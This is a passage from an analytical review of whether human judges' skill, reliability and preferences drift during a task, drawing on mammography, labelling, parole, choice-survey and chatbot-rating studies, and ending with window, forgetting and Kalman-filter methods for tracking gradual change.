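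Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, questioned whether the laboratory result carries over to ordinary work. Of 608 studies of the decrement in the Medline database, they found only four that observed people doing their real jobs, and the results of those four conflicted. They therefore analysed English screening records, in which 360 experts had read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,069,566 women. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall significantly over as many as 200 women read without a break of 20 minutes or more. As they went on, they recalled fewer women for further tests (4.66 per cent at the start and 3.24 per cent at the 200th woman), and their mean time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each list in opposite orders.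 Recalls fell over the session for both, so the fall was not simply due to easier cases at the end of the list.

A result of "no significant fall" does not rule out a small one. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further women, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall in the odds of about 8 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent.

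A Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists did find a decline (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*). After adjustment for time of day and differences between radiologists, detections fell 10 per cent, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th position in a batch to 3.6 at the 200th. The English and Norwegian results are therefore closer than the two studies' conclusions suggest.

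Even a real drop in detections need not be a drop in skill. Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, d′, from the criterion c, which measures how much suspicion the reader requires before raising an alarm:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Between the 10th and the 150th position, the Norwegian radiologists' hit rate fell from 88.6 to 85.9 per cent, but their false-alarm rate also fell, from 5.2 to 4.1 per cent. Those figures give a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th position and 2.82 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists could tell the images apart about as well as before, but they had become slower to raise an alarm. (The hit rates are somewhat too high in absolute terms, because Backmann and colleagues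 counted only the cancers that at least one of two readers had flagged.)

Under the theory's standard assumptions, the strength of evidence that a reader requires is exp(c × d′), which rises by about 40 per cent here. A reader whose skill stayed constant would behave this way if they came to give missed cancers about 30 per cent less weight relative to false alarms, or to expect cancers to be about 30 per cent rarer. Backmann and colleagues suggest that expectations explain part of the decline, since a reader who has just cleared a hundred healthy women may expect the next one to be healthy too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also interpret both countries' results as a shift in threshold. An analyst who looked only at missed cancers would call the same pattern a loss of skill, and one who inferred the readers' values from their recalls might conclude that they had come to care less about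 missing cancers.

The contrast with Mackworth's observers is probably partly due to pacing. A jump of the clock hand is over in a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, and the English experts also chose when to take breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that in a study of 22 airport screeners, the decrement was slight at low and medium workloads but developed at high ones. Most preference labelling lets people set their own pace, so it is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen. Driving, or steering a robot in real time, is more like watching radar.

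### Labelling sessions

CIFAR-10H is a public dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, frogs and ships. The workers also answered ten attention checks, and the dataset records all their answers in order. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent. Mou and colleagues compared the first and second 100 images of each session and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks, and Mou and colleagues cite those nine as evidence that people drift even on a simple task.

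Some drops of this size will occur by luck. A worker with a constant accuracy of 94.9 per cent has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one, so we would expect a little over one such worker in the whole dataset. The expected number is higher if accuracy varies between workers, because less accurate workers have noisier scores. For example, if a tenth of the workers were steady at 85 per cent and the rest at 96 per cent, the average would still be 94.9 per cent, but we would expect about five such drops by luck. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all 18 cases, but it could explain several of the nine.

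The individual curves are better evidence than the count. Worker 1004 passed nine of the ten attention checks, fell to about 15 per cent accuracy around images 100 to 120, and then returned to the earlier level. Someone who is steadily 95 per cent accurate would almost never get seventeen out of twenty wrong by chance, and other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so this worker's reliability did change, and by a large amount. Even a fall from 95 to 85 per cent on a two-option question would mean that β had dropped by about 40 per cent.

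Such changes are rare, however. The 18 workers are 0.7 per cent of the total, and the nine who passed the checks are 0.35 per cent. Mou and colleagues looked for falls and do not report how many workers improved by as much, so their analysis does not show whether workers tend to get worse. It also misses moderate changes. A worker whose accuracy slips from 97 to 93 per cent makes more than twice as many mistakes in the second half, but the fall is well below the 10-point threshold.

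Labels of opinion or tone are harder to check because no answer key exists, so researchers usually measure how often labellers agree. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by labelling at random and 100 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means that any two students agreed on about 94 per cent of tweets in the first batch and about 68 per cent in the seventh.

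The students also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but the runs alone are weak evidence. A perfectly attentive labeller would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels if tweets with the final dataset's mix of labels arrived in random order. A later batch with 60 per cent neutral tweets, 30 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive would raise that average to nearly 1.9.

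Speed did not explain the falling agreement. Agreement held steady between the first and second batches, when the students sped up most, and fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off. The time between the students' labels for the same tweet was a much better predictor. Kappa was 98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 65 on the 2,148 tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Labelling was more spread out in the later batches, some of which coincided with tests and assignment deadlines at the university.

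Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the decline in agreement to scheduling, but a kappa of 98 is remarkably high for a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. Agreement was only 80 when the labels came between one minute and one hour apart, and people's standards seem unlikely to drift that much within an hour. The tool hid the students' labels from one another, but the timestamps do not rule out that the students sat together and talked during the early batches. If they did, the early agreement would be too high, and part of the later decline would be a return to independent judgment.

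The fall in agreement could mean that the students became careless, or that each settled into a consistent but different idea of where "neutral" ends. Having them relabel some early tweets would help to tell these apart, because only a new standard would shift their labels for borderline tweets consistently in one direction. The campaign lasted about ten weeks, so it is better evidence about long projects than about an afternoon of labelling.

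### Comparing radiologists at different hours

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists as evidence of drift. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, fell from 82.74 per cent early in the morning to 71.70 per cent late in the morning. The same people seem to have got worse within a few hours.

The figure comes from *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), in which radiologists read test mammograms at workshops. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), a conference paper on the same research, describes 197 reading assessments. There were 197 radiologists, which implies one assessment each, so the 82.74 and 71.70 per cent almost certainly come from different people, some reading between 8 and 10 and others between 10 and 12.

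Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and specialist training, but radiologists who choose an early session may differ in other ways from those who come later. Specificity rose again to 81.39 per cent between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, then fell to 73.95 per cent between 4 and 6, which does not fit steadily growing tiredness. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), a trade-press account of the research, the team ruled out fatigue because the sessions did not resemble a normal working day.

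Each test contained 40 healthy cases, so the difference between early and late morning is four or five extra false alarms per reader. Neither the share of cancers located nor a combined measure of accuracy differed significantly. The team suggests that late-morning readers may have been quicker to call an image suspicious, which would again be a shift in threshold. The study is evidence that time of day may matter, but it cannot show that any one radiologist changed.

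Elizabeth Krupinski of the University of Arizona and her colleagues tested 40 readers on 60 X-ray examinations before and after a working day, and found accuracy about 4 per cent lower afterwards, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Krupinski called the difference small and said the sample was just large enough to detect it.

### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and so worsens their later decisions. The most famous evidence is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of Israeli parole hearings. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a food break.

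A fall in β would move a judge towards granting half of the requests, so it could not produce this shift towards refusing nearly all of them. The usual explanation is that a tired judge falls back on the easy or safe option, which here means leaving the prisoner where they are.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) offered a simpler explanation in their critique. They found that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Suppose a judge grants 65 per cent of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 15 per cent from those without. If the prisoners without lawyers always come last, the approval rate will fall during every session even if the judge applies the same standards throughout.

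Norwegian mammogram records can mislead in a similar way. Before adjustment, radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three women in a batch and 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann et al. suspected that co-workers sometimes pointed out worrying images, which the radiologists then read first, so the researchers left the first three positions out of their adjusted estimates.

The size of the parole effect is also hard to believe. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent would divide the odds of parole by about 35. If a few hours without food did that to experienced professionals, courts and hospitals would have noticed long ago. According to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, the debate that followed was mainly about an overestimated effect. A later unpublished replication found a weaker effect,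 and further studies of courts have produced evidence both for and against it.

In medicine, researchers have found that clinicians prescribe more antibiotics and opioids at later appointments, and give higher urgency ratings the longer they have worked since a break. Andersson and colleagues object that the theory of fatigue rarely predicts the direction of the change. A tired nurse might end calls sooner to save effort or take longer because thinking has become harder, so a researcher could attribute either trend to fatigue.

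They tried to avoid this by fixing their hypotheses and analysis before the main test. Their data came from a Swedish telephone service where specialised nurses judge how urgently callers need care. Calls go to whichever nurse is available, so nurses can't put off difficult patients. The researchers treated fatigue as making information harder to gather, and predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and give higher urgency ratings on average. They tested both predictions by comparing nurses working at the same hour, some near the end of a morning shift and others just starting an afternoon shift, and by comparing calls before and after breaks.

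In every main test, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was above 22, meaning the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as they were under the predicted effect. A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and it can favour no effect even when there is a very small one. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to particular settings, remains possible. They also measured only which ratings the nurses gave, not whether those ratings were correct. The result is still strong evidence against a large, general tendency for people to change their decisions merely because they have already made many.

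### When changes cancel out

Average skill can stay flat while individuals change in opposite directions. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues also had ten radiologists read 60 mammogram cases without a break, in three series of 20 chosen to be similarly difficult. All ten read the cases in the same order, taking about 90 minutes. In his thesis, *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (2022), Alshabibi reports that the more experienced readers detected more cancers in the last series, while the less experienced readers got worse. If the two groups were the same size and changed by the same amount, the average would not move. Ten readers are too few to establish how experience affects stamina, but the result shows why an analyst should look at people separately.

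In a study of eighteen American radiologists, the odds that a less experienced reader would recall a woman rose by 11.5 per cent with each hour of reading, the medical news site MDedge reported. In the English data, recalls fell with time on task. The direction of the change may therefore depend on who is working and under what conditions.

Practice and fatigue can also cancel out within one person. Suppose a labeller starts at 85 per cent accuracy, improves steadily to 95 per cent by the middle of the session, then falls steadily back to 85 per cent as they tire. Both halves average 90 per cent, so comparing them would suggest that the labeller's skill stayed constant.

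A single downward slope would also miss the partial recovery that can follow a break. English mammogram readers recalled about 5 per cent of women at the start of the working day and 3.5 per cent by the 200th woman, but a short break pushed the rate partly back up. Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), whose results Mou and colleagues reuse, compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions matched less closely as each day went on. The match partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week.

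Whether a change in skill shows up can depend on where the analyst divides the session. Worker 1004 in the CIFAR-10H data fell from 95 to 15 per cent accuracy for twenty images, and so gave sixteen fewer correct answers. The lapse was almost entirely in the second half of the session, so comparing the two halves showed a large drop. If it had begun ten images earlier, each half would have lost eight correct answers and the comparison would have shown no change. Shorter blocks would reveal the lapse wherever it fell, but they are noisier. For a worker who is 95 per cent accurate, the standard error is about 2 points over 100 images and 5 points over 20, so blocks of 20 can reveal a collapse in one person's attention but not a gradual decline of a few points.

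## Do preferences themselves change during a task?

The best evidence on whether preferences change during a task comes from choice surveys, in which each person makes a series of choices between options with listed features, such as two routes that differ in travel time and toll. Economists use these surveys to put a price on things like an hour saved or a species protected. Preferences have no correct answers, so if a traveller agrees to pay $3 to save ten minutes at the start of a survey and turns down the same offer at the end, neither answer is a mistake. The analyst has to judge from the whole pattern of choices whether the traveller's tastes have changed or the answers have become careless.

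### Do people tire of choice surveys?

Survey researchers have long worried that people get bored and answer carelessly towards the end. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for this in five transport surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. The surveys covered about 7,200 people in nine groups. Each person faced up to 8, 15 or 16 choices, in an order randomized for that person.

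Hess and colleagues fixed β at 1 for the first task because only the product of β and θ can be estimated from choices. They then assumed that θ never changes and estimated one common factor, β_t, for all the weights at each later task. They used this model to test whether letting β_t vary improved the fit by more than chance would, whether β_t rose or fell during the survey, and whether allowing for this variation altered the estimated trade-offs, such as dollars per hour saved. Next, they dropped the assumption about θ and estimated every weight separately for each position in the survey. They tested whether this fitted better still, whether choices became easier or harder to predict, and whether any single weight changed by more than the common factor could explain.

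They found no general fall in β. In the first of three groups from Atlanta, 1,563 people who chose between free lanes, toll lanes and carpooling, β was the same on the eighth choice as on the first. The standard errors in that group are about 0.05, so a fall of much more than 10 per cent would have shown up. In the third Atlanta group, β rose to 1.23 by the eighth choice. Among Sydney commuters, it reached 1.34 on the sixteenth. But the Sydney survey had only 237 people and a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily miss a moderate rise or fall. Allowing for these changes made almost no difference to the trade-offs. In the third Atlanta group, the value of an hour changed from $8.12 to $8.09.

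Reliability did seem to fall sharply in one group, Danish travellers who were not commuting. Their β fell from 1 on the first choice to 0.35 on the second and stayed below 1 afterwards. Hess and colleagues traced this to the first question, where an unusually large share of people picked the option on the left and travel time had no statistically significant effect. A habit of picking the left option is easy to predict, so the model estimated high reliability for that question, and β appeared to drop when people started comparing the options properly.

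The evidence that θ changed is more mixed than the paper suggests. Hess and colleagues report that a model with separate weights for each question position fitted better than one with a varying β in eight of the nine groups. But for the British survey and the main Sydney one, their tables count the extra parameters as if people had answered only eight questions. With seven weights for each of 16 positions, the Sydney model has 90 more parameters than the varying-β model, not the 34 listed in the tables. With the correct number, the improvement in fit could easily be due to chance for the Sydney commuters (p is about 0.7) and is borderline for the other Sydney drivers (about 0.06). It remains significant for the British rail survey (about 0.01), and the error does not affect the Atlanta and Danish groups, who did face eight questions. All these tests also treat each person's choices as independent,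 which makes chance variation look more significant than it is.

When the weights changed, they mostly grew. People in the third Atlanta group became more sensitive to tolls and travel time. Respondents in the British survey gave more weight to time, cost and safety, though the increases differed in size. Across the surveys, the amount people would pay for an improvement rose more often than it fell. Hess and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to spend at first and then learned the trade-offs.

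### The study that started the worry

The usual evidence for fatigue in choice surveys comes from Bradley and Daly's 1992 conference paper, *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, which is normally cited in its 1994 journal version. They analysed 2,929 choices between train services by 234 people in the Netherlands. The first choice was an obvious warm-up, so they set β to 1 for the second. It fell to 0.69 by the eighth choice, 0.37 by the twelfth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. Someone who picked the better train 80 per cent of the time on the second question would pick it only 58 per cent of the time by the end.

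Hess and colleagues think the survey's design may explain the difference. Interview software drew up nine train services for each person and offered them in pairs until it could work out the person's complete ranking. The same services therefore kept coming back, which was likely to bore people.

The stopping rule may have caused a second problem. People answered different numbers of questions, mostly between 10 and 16, so only those whose rankings took longest to settle answered the last ones. If the software skipped pairs whose order already followed from earlier answers, the last pairs would also tend to be those the person found hardest to separate. Bradley and Daly fitted one set of weights for everyone. A pair that was close for one traveller could look easy by the average weights, and that traveller's hesitation would then lower the estimated β. Some of the decline may therefore come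 from which people and questions were left.

The same paper also found that β fell within a single exercise. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine cards by preference, and Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. By the eighth choice, β had fallen to between 19% and 24% of its starting value in all three experiments. The decline disappeared when they replaced the real rankings with simulated ones with constant random error, so the method had not caused it. People seem to order their favourites more carefully than the options they don't want. When an analyst splits a labeller's ranking of several chatbot answers into pairs, the bottom pairs may therefore be less informative than the top ones.

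Other studies have had mixed results. Of those that Hess and colleagues review, several found no change, and some found that β rose over the first six to ten questions and then fell. In one survey of sixteen questions, the last answer was the most reliable.

### How many people change?

As with skill, an average can hide a minority whose preferences change a lot. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, tried to estimate the size of that minority. They interviewed 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland about saving rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each person chose 16 times between two conservation schemes and doing nothing. The schemes cost money and saved different numbers of species, while doing nothing was free and let all five species die out.

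Campbell and colleagues used a latent-class model, which assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several types, without specifying which, and estimates the share of each type along with the weights. Their model had seven types. One keeps the same θ and β throughout. Three have a different θ in the early questions, the late questions or both, and the other three have a different β at those times. The early phase was the first eight questions, the middle phase the next four and the late phase the last four. They chose this split because it generally fitted best.

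About 66 per cent of respondents belonged to the type that never changed. Roughly 17 per cent changed their preferences, and about another 17 per cent changed in reliability. Most of those whose preferences changed had different preferences in both the early and late phases than in the middle phase. The model had no type for people who changed in both preferences and reliability.

The changes are suspiciously large. In the middle phase, each extra euro lowered a scheme's value by 0.010, so if two schemes differed only by €10 in cost, a person would choose the cheaper one 52 per cent of the time. For the people whose preferences changed, each extra euro lowered the value by 0.389 in the early phase, which raises that figure to 98 per cent. The effect of cost was even larger in the late phase, when the number of species saved no longer had a clear effect. It is hard to believe that anyone's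 feelings about €10 changed this much and then changed back within one interview. Campbell and colleagues suggest that these people were processing the questions differently, for instance by just picking the cheaper scheme.

Some of the respondents classified as changing may not have changed at all. Campbell and colleagues gave everyone the same cost weight, except where it shifted between phases, so their model had no suitable type for somebody who picked the cheapest scheme all sixteen times. The closest type would be the one with a high cost weight in the early and late phases, which fits twelve of the sixteen answers. The model would then count a steady person as someone who changed twice. The same problem affects β, since no type covers people who are steadily more reliable than the rest. The true share of stable respondents could well be above two-thirds.

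When Campbell and colleagues assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, β appeared to be about 12 per cent lower in the late phase than in the middle one, which looks like ordinary fatigue. In the model with seven types, the people whose β changed were about fifteen times more reliable early on than in the middle, and the rest did not change, so the mild average decline described neither group. The choice of model also affected the policy result, raising the typical amount people would pay to save one species from about €25 in the simplest model to about €40 in the one with seven types.

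In *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) think that differences between people help explain why studies of survey fatigue disagree. They show that the size of an apparent order effect depends on whether the analyst allows for unobserved differences in people's tastes and in how reliably they choose.

For example, suppose one option is worth 4 more than the other to half the respondents and only 0.5 more to the rest, and fatigue cuts everyone's β from 1 to 0.5. The overall share choosing the better option falls from 80 to 72 per cent. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same tastes will infer that β fell by 32 per cent rather than 50. People with strong preferences still choose the better option most of the time when tired, which hides much of the decline.

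In the Atlanta data, the evidence for a change in β depended on whether Hess and colleagues let the weights differ between people. In the third group, β clearly rose when everyone had the same weights, but the rise no longer improved the fit significantly when the weights could differ. In the first group, letting β change improved the fit only when the weights could differ.

### Discovering a taste or making one up

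If answers change early in a survey and then settle, whether it makes sense to discard the early ones and trust the rest depends on why the answers changed.

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice before their choices reflect them. Campbell and colleagues cite experiments by Plott and Zeiler (2005) as support. People typically demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and repeated practice shrank that gap in the experiments.

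Danish travellers who stopped favouring the left-hand option had probably learned how the questions work, which is a gain in skill. A respondent who had never thought about rare trout before the interview may also have had to learn what they liked.

The rival view is that people often have no settled preference and construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested it in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) by playing people an unpleasant noise through headphones. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and the gap persisted as they heard more of the noise. Both groups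 asked for more money to hear longer noises, so they had consistent views about how much worse a long noise was than a short one, but their overall price level came from an arbitrary number.

Both views predict that answers will become more consistent, since a person who has constructed a preference can stick to it. A rising β therefore does not show that people are discovering anything. The predictions differ when the analyst varies the starting point:

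| Evidence | If people discover a preference | If people construct one |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency during the session | Rises | Often rises |
| Groups given different opening prices | Converge with practice | Stay apart |
| Same people later, with a new opening price | Return to the same values | Follow the new price |

The evidence on the second row conflicts. In the noise experiment, the difference between the groups persisted. Hess and colleagues describe a study by Bateman and co-workers, also from 2008, in which people put money values on a series of unfamiliar public goods. An opening price strongly influenced the first valuation, but the effect shrank with each repetition and eventually disappeared. People who hear an annoying noise again learn more about the noise, but they get no reason to think 40 cents is a better price than 60. In the public goods study, people may have had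 more to learn about the procedure.

An analyst can run the same check in any survey. A study of road choice, for example, could start half its van drivers with a £1 toll and the other half with a £10 toll. If the drivers are discovering what they want, the two groups' later answers should agree. If the answers still differ, discarding the first few questions gives a precise estimate of a preference that the survey helped to create. Averaging over several starting tolls removes the influence of any single one, but the result still depends on which tolls the analyst chose.

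### Effort, impatience and mood

Besides their goals in the task, people may want to save effort, finish early or do something more interesting, and these motives can become stronger as the session goes on.

Wiehler and colleagues (2022) kept about 40 people at mental tasks for more than six hours (*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*). One group did demanding versions of the tasks and the other did easy ones. From time to time, everyone chose between rewards that differed in size, delay and the effort needed to earn them. By the end, people in the demanding group had shifted towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort, even when these were smaller. The researchers also found signs that glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, had built up in a region at the front of the brain used for controlled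 thinking.

A change in what people wanted explains a consistent shift towards easy and immediate rewards better than a fall in β does. But the groups were small, and the brain measurements are correlational, so hard work could affect both glutamate and choices without one causing the other. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the laboratory, because Swedish telephone nurses did not fall back on their usual ratings late in a shift.

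A growing dislike of effort can look exactly like a loss of skill. Suppose a labeller compares two chatbot answers and can skim them or read them closely. Close reading raises the chance of picking the better answer from 75 to 90 per cent. If the labeller values a correct choice at 1, close reading adds 0.15 in expected value. In the morning, the labeller's dislike of the extra effort is 0.10 on the same scale, so the labeller reads closely. By evening it has risen to 0.20, so the labeller skims. The log odds of a correct choice fall from 2.2 to 1.1, and an analyst who fits the Boltzmann model will conclude that β has halved.

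The labeller can still read as well as before. If the bonus for a correct choice doubled, close reading would be worth 0.30, and β would return to its morning level. Higher pay would not reverse a real loss of ability. An analyst can tell reduced effort from lost ability by raising the reward for a few questions with known answers late in the session.

The effort of checking answers can also distort θ. A tired labeller may start to favour shorter answers because they are quicker to check. The labels would then show a growing preference for short answers, and a chatbot trained on them would give shorter answers to people who were not tired and might have wanted the detail.

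People's moods also change during simple tasks. *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw and colleagues, 2023) combined 19 groups totalling 28,482 people, who rated their mood at intervals while they rested or did repetitive tasks. Mood fell steadily, by 13.8 per cent after about seven minutes of rest. People were also less likely to gamble in a task that followed a rest period.

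The sample is large enough to leave little doubt about the decline in mood. The link to preferences is less certain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from gambling, and a person can feel worse without wanting anything different. If mood does affect choices, a warm-up period would let people learn the task before the main questions, but they would also start those questions in a lower mood.

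### Raters who revise their criteria

People who judge chatbot answers often have to decide what counts as a good answer while they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool to write criteria for a language model's outputs and then graded examples. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the examples, but they learned what those criteria should have been as they graded. Some added criteria after seeing an unexpected kind of failure, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. The researchers called this criteria drift.

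The models of 2024 made different mistakes from current ones, and nine people are too few to show how commonly raters' standards change during grading. But the cause does not depend on the model. Nobody can list every fault before seeing the outputs, so early grades follow a less complete standard than later ones. A rater who can regrade the early examples can easily fix this. In most preference datasets, however, the early labels are not revised, so a pooled estimate mixes the two standards.

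The mix of examples people see can also shift the standard they apply. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites Levari and colleagues (2018), who showed that people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is in what they are shown. A labeller who sees fewer and fewer harmful answers may start to call milder ones harmful. The analyst would then infer that the labeller had become stricter, although the labeller might not have noticed any change.

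### Inconsistency without drift

Raters also contradict themselves in ways unrelated to time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in the datasets PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a request is. The researchers collected pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent.

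The corresponding figure for PluriHarms is 36 per cent, but it includes pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other. For pairs that differed only in wording, 71 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

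In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 57 per cent of the 44 pairs the person had no real preference to report, and that in another 32 per cent they had constructed one on the spot. Because the pairs were selected for large differences, these percentages do not show how often either happens in the whole dataset. Some of the differences may also arise because people in PRISM often score several answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a high score next to poor answers and a low one next to good ones.

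None of this is evidence of drift. Suppose a person's score for an item at time t is

score_t = m + d × t + e_t,

where m is their opinion at the start, d is the rate at which it drifts, and e_t is random error. If d is zero and the error has a standard deviation of 21 points, two scores for the same item will differ by 23.7 points on average, which is the average difference in PRISM. A person whose opinion never moved could therefore produce all the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured. In the notation of preference inference, such a person has a low β and a constant θ.

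To detect drift, an analyst has to subtract each earlier score from the later one and average the signed differences. Averaging cancels random errors but leaves any shared drift. With 683 pairs and the same amount of error, the standard error of that average would be about 1.1 points if the pairs were independent, so even a drift of 3 points would be visible. Ghafouri and colleagues' main results give only the sizes of the differences, without their signs.

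Raters' inconsistency can bias a dataset even if it stays constant throughout the task. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the difference. Either way, this is a difference between raters, and it could exist even if no rater changed during the task.

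Zamaraeva and colleagues tested for change over time while studying whether readers are annoyed by the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as common in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, in two batches, without knowing where each use came from. In each batch, 40 early items were repeated later, disguised as new ones. One annotator gave the repeated items the same label 76 per cent of the time and the other 84 per cent, and few of the changes were into or out of "annoying". The repeats therefore show plenty of inconsistency but little sign of a steady change in taste.

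The repeats could not have revealed a moderate change in how easily an annotator was annoyed. Each annotator had only about 80 repeats, and fewer than one use in ten was labelled annoying, so an annotator who became 50% more likely to label a use annoying would have added only three or four such labels. The repeats also came from the same batch as the originals, so they cannot reveal a change between batches.

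The overall rates suggest that preferences may have changed. The second annotator labelled more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first. The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and labelled 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying in the main set but 17.9 per cent in a set labelled later, which Zamaraeva and colleagues say fits growing sensitivity. But the second annotator's rate fell between the same two sets, from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent. The average of the two annotators' rates hides these opposite changes, showing only a small rise from 9.9 to about 11.5 per cent.

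## How can an estimate follow gradual change?

If a person's preferences or reliability drift during a task, a pooled estimate describes an average of past values, which may be far from the current ones. An analyst can give more weight to recent choices, but each choice is noisy, so an estimate based on only a few is imprecise. Methods for following gradual change differ mainly in how they balance these two errors.

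### Choosing how much of the past to use

Suppose an analyst repeatedly measures the penalty that the van driver attaches to a dangerous junction. Between readings, the true penalty takes a random step up or down with variance q = 0.01, so it typically moves by about 0.1 per reading and about 1 over 100 readings. Each reading contains a random error with variance r = 1.

The simplest method is a sliding window, which averages the last n readings and ignores the rest. Random errors in the readings contribute r/n to the error variance of this average. The penalty has also moved since the older readings, which contributes about qn/3. The total is therefore about

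r/n + qn/3,

which is smallest near n = √(3r/q) ≈ 17. The error variance there is 0.11. The mean of the last three readings has an error variance of 0.34, almost all of it from noise. The mean of the last 200 has 0.67, almost all of it from readings that are out of date.

At this rate of drift, the average of twenty readings is about as good as the average of seventeen, so an analyst with only twenty would gain almost nothing by dropping the oldest three.

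A window counts the 17th most recent reading fully and the 18th not at all. Exponential forgetting instead reduces the weight of each reading by a constant proportion as it ages. The analyst can do this without storing the old readings, by using a constant step size α:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (new reading − old estimate).

With α = 0.095, a reading's weight halves about every seven readings, and the error variance is 0.095. The exact value of α is not critical, since the error variance is 0.118 with α = 0.05 and 0.129 with α = 0.2. An ordinary running average uses the same formula but sets α to 1/n at the nth reading, so by the 200th reading, a new reading barely changes the average.

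The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates the step size from q and r. It keeps an estimate and a variance P that measures how uncertain the estimate is. For each new reading, the analyst:

1. adds q to P, because the penalty may have moved;
2. calculates the step size K = P/(P + r);
3. moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction K of the difference;
4. multiplies P by 1 − K, because the reading has reduced the uncertainty.

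If P starts at 1, the first three step sizes are 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. They eventually settle at 0.095, and the filter then matches exponential forgetting with the best constant step size. If the changes in the true value and the errors in the readings follow normal distributions, no other method that uses only past readings has a lower error variance.

### What forgetting costs when nothing changes

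If the driver's penalty never changes, an old reading is as informative as a new one, and forgetting old readings only loses information. The table compares error variances after 200 readings with and without drift.

| Method | Drift (q = 0.01) | No drift (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 200 readings | 0.67 | 0.005 |
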